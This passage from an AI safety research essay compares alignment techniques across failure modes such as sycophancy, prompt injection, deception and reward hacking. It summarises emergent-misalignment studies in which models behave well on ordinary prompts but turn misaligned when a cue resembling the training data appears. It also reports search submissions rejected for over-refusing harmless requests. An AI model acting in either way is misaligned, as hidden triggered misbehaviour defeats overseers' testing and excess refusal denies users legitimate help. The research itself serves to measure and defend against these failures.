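| Alignment failure | What the benchmarks look for | Model |
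|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's belief instead of the truth | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Helping with a disguised harmful request | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in material it processes | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful steps for needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Stating under pressure what it knows to be false | Gemma-2-2B |
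| Hallucination | Making claims that its source doesn't support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it shouldn't | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the user's real goal | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it doesn't know | Olmo-3-7B |

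These are bad outcomes, whereas the columns of the seven-by-seven grid are conditions that might lead to them. A builder could use the list as the columns of a separate grid, or use its benchmarks to define failure within a cell. For example, researchers could train a model with RLHF on tasks that are hard to judge, then use the deception benchmarks to decide whether RLHF failed.

The agents tuned their methods on three to five benchmarks per failure. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method closed:

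share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 closes half the gap to 1. The overall score is the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, so it is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Shares of 0.8, 0.7 and 0 give a score of 0, while three shares of 0.5, which have the same ordinary average, give 0.5.

That strictness is useful because success on one benchmark may not carry over to others. When one team of agents tuned its method on a single prompt-injection benchmark, the best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. It closed only 2.0% of the gap on a second prompt-injection benchmark and did worse than the untrained model on a third (−11.9%). When agents used the full set of benchmarks, the leading method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

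The share of the gap closed still can't go straight into a cell, because it measures improvement, not the remaining risk. Closing half the gap could mean reducing a failure rate from 60% to 30% or from 10% to 5%. The best scores are also somewhat inflated, since each is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results. Accuracy at following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The capability check didn't flag these losses because it had so few test questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

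The biggest gap for a grid is that Chen and colleagues scored most methods only on the one failure each targeted, which was all they needed to measure. Ten methods and ten failures make 100 cells. The ten on the diagonal have values, but the other 90 are largely empty. The main experiments therefore don't show whether the method that reduced deception also reduced sycophancy or made it worse. The ten diagonal values also aren't comparable with one another, because they come from five different models.

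### Runs that targeted all ten failures together

Chen and colleagues also ran searches in which every method had to deal with ten failures at once. Twelve agents worked for a week on each of two larger open models, GLM-4-32B and Qwen2.5-72B. The list of failures partly differed from the earlier one, adding failures such as self-harm and emotional reliance and leaving out prompt injection and power seeking. An automated audit of 548 conversations rated each submitted model on all ten.

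A plain geometric mean would have been too harsh here, since one unimproved failure out of ten would have made the whole score zero. The researchers therefore multiplied the geometric mean over the failures that improved by the proportion that improved. If six of the ten failures improve and each closes 0.4 of its gap, the score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

Reducing one of the ten failures was fairly compatible with reducing the others. On the smaller model, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten, and on the larger one, 141 of 227 did. Willingness to help with harmful requests got worse most often, in 135 submissions on the smaller model and 51 on the larger, but only two submissions in both runs made any failure significantly worse.

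The main conflict was with helpfulness. Chen and colleagues rejected 73 submissions on the smaller model, 69 of them because the model had begun to refuse more harmless requests. The highest-scoring submission, at 48.0 out of 100, was among those 69, while the best accepted submission scored 21.6. A grid built from such tests needs to record excessive refusals beside the scores, because otherwise the technique that refuses most will look safest.

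In a third run, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model.

These runs fill whole rows, so a builder could use them to see which methods leave the same failures uncorrected. But many of the rows may describe similar methods, since 98% of the agents' methods in the earlier search against sycophancy were versions of one approach.

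### Failures that ordinary tests miss

Even a fully measured row can mislead if the tests leave out the conditions under which a technique fails. *Constitutional Adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) found that safety instructions at the start of a conversation protected a model well against misuse when the conversation was short. With enough harmless text between the instructions and the harmful request, the model did worse than one with no instructions. If the tests had used only short conversations, the instructions would have received a tick for misuse.

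Dubiński and colleagues found a more troubling version of this in emergent misalignment. They tested three common remedies:

- mixing good examples into the bad training data;
- training on good examples after the bad ones;
- inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, so that the model doesn't learn it as its normal character.

All three seemed to work, or at least help, when the researchers asked ordinary questions, but the misalignment came back when the prompts resembled the training data.

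In one experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes. The 20% that were for fish contained poison, and the rest were harmless. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

The table shows the average share of misaligned answers in other experiments. The only cue was an instruction to write the answer as a Python string for the insecure-code models, and the training instruction itself for inoculation prompting.

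| Remedy | Model | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixing, with 20% insecure code | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 10,000 good examples after insecure code | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Inoculation prompting, Hitler persona | GPT-4.1 | 6% | 13% |

Later training on good examples held up best, and its remaining rate is small. In the last experiment, the training data included answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation prompting, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the answer format from the training data. Inoculation brought this close to zero in most models, but restoring the training instruction raised it to almost 100%. Telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

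The overall failure rate can therefore be low even when the rate under a specific condition is high. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 contains a cue, and 22.3% of the answers in those conversations are misaligned. The overall rate is then about 0.02%, and a sample of 800 answers would most likely contain no misaligned ones.

Giving the two situations separate values fixes this. Suppose both values again start at 0.3, weighted as ten observations, and three trained models all pass with ordinary prompts and all fail with cues. The value for ordinary prompts becomes 3 / 13 = 0.23, and the value for prompts with cues becomes 6 / 13 = 0.46. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) similarly tests inoculated models once without the training instruction and once with it restored.

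Finding the right cues is harder, because someone who hasn't seen the bad training data is unlikely to guess them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the prompts that most strongly revived the suppressed behaviour were those that produced internal activity in the model most similar to that produced by the inoculation context. This similarity predicted a prompt's effect better than similarity between the texts did, so a tester could use it to choose which prompts to try first.

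According to *ContextLift* (2026), the model learns to link a context with bad answers because the two always occur together in the training data. Developers can also address this cause by adding good answers in the same context, which breaks the link, while general safety examples leave it intact. The method covers only contexts that appear in the training data, and the evidence comes from one seven-billion-parameter model.

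Dubiński and colleagues' experiments were also small, and they didn't include reinforcement learning. Conditions closer to commercial training reduced the problem. When GPT-4.1 trained on false trivia answers it had written itself, the inoculation instruction brought back misalignment in 11.6% of answers, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's false answers. With DeepSeek-V3.1, including written reasoning in the training data cut the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers still consider the three remedies worth using, provided that developers don't assume a model that passes ordinary tests is free of misalignment.

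### The emergent misalignment column revisited

Representation engineering's tick in this column was inferred from persona features, the internal patterns associated with emergent misalignment. Mai has since helped to test that inference. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then adjusted individual features while the models ran. In one of the best cases, a model trained on medical advice went from 66 misaligned answers out of 240 (27.5%) to three (1.25%).

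Models trained on bad security advice were harder to correct. In two of the four models, one feature caused the most misalignment when researchers turned it up, but turning it down did not reliably cure the misalignment.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervened during the narrow training instead, penalising a model for strengthening a chosen set of features. At a strong setting, this cut emergent misalignment by 93% on average across six subjects, and the model still learned its narrow task almost as well. The misalignment returned with longer training, apparently through other features or layers.

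Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, removed a whole group of persona patterns throughout training. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, but the model also failed to learn the narrow task it was being trained on. That task was giving bad advice, so the loss did no harm here, but a developer might lose a useful task in the same way. Nadaf also tried three ways of editing the model after training, and none removed the tendency to give misaligned answers.

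| Version of representation engineering | Effect on emergent misalignment | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting features while the model runs (Vetter and colleagues) | Down to 1% to 2.5% of answers in the best cases | Depends on the feature and the training data |
| Penalising features during training (Ustaomeroglu and Qu) | 93% lower on average | Returns under prolonged training |
| Removing persona patterns during training (Nadaf) | From 27.7% to zero | Also blocks the narrow task |
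| Editing the model after training (Nadaf) | Tendency remains | Patterns can form again |

Another result supports ticking this cell. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes earlier work by Casademunt and colleagues, who removed chosen patterns from the model during training but not during testing. Misalignment from training on insecure code fell about tenfold in one model and sixfold in another.

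The tick therefore has support for developers who control the training and know what to look for, but none for edits made after the damage has occurred. "Partial" is still the better mark, and experiments now support it. The cell also needs a second value for prompts with cues, but Vetter and colleagues' eight standard questions can't supply that value. This matters for debate combined with representation engineering because that pair relies on this cell.

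RLHF should keep its cross, but for a different reason. Dung and Mai pointed out that models already trained with RLHF could still become misaligned after narrow training. A developer might instead use RLHF after the narrow training, to repair the model. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues tried this on models that had learned to cheat on tasks. The misalignment disappeared in tests resembling ordinary chat, but up to 70% of it remained when the models worked as agents. A grid builder who looked only at the chat results would have changed the cross to a tick.

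The new experiments don't test RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization or debate, whose crosses still rest on their similarity to other ways of training language models. They also don't test iterated amplification or Scientist AI, which have ticks because they supposedly avoid pretraining, where the persona features are thought to originate. Nadaf found the persona patterns before any narrow training began, but in a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so it is still unclear where they originate. Vetter and colleagues found that training on web documents linked to the features did not reliably produce misalignment, while training on AI-written questions and answers based on the same documents did. Pretraining may be only part of the cause, and both ticks need a note that they are untested.

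### Measuring whether techniques fail together

Tests can also replace guesses about how techniques' failures are related, but researchers must first decide what "failing together" means. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards on two language models and separated three meanings:

- The same kinds of case defeat both safeguards when each faces its own inputs.
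- Both safeguards fail on the same input.
- The assembled stack fails as a whole.

None of the three can replace the others. The joint failure formula concerns failures in the same situation, so the second matches it most closely. A developer about to release a system mostly needs the third.

A correlation between two safeguards also needs a baseline. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same test twice on a model with no safeguards, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.62. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. A correlation of 0.6 between two alignment techniques might therefore mean only that researchers had tested both on the same cases.

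Some cases are harder than others, an effect Eckhardt and Lee described for software. Excluding pairs with one especially strong safeguard, case difficulty explained 71% of the association between safeguards on one model. It explained about half that share on the other model, though failures on that model were too rare for a precise baseline.

A builder shouldn't subtract the contribution of hard cases from the joint failure probability, because techniques that fail together on those cases still leave the developer unprotected. It is better to measure how hard each case is with no technique applied and give the hard cases their own column.
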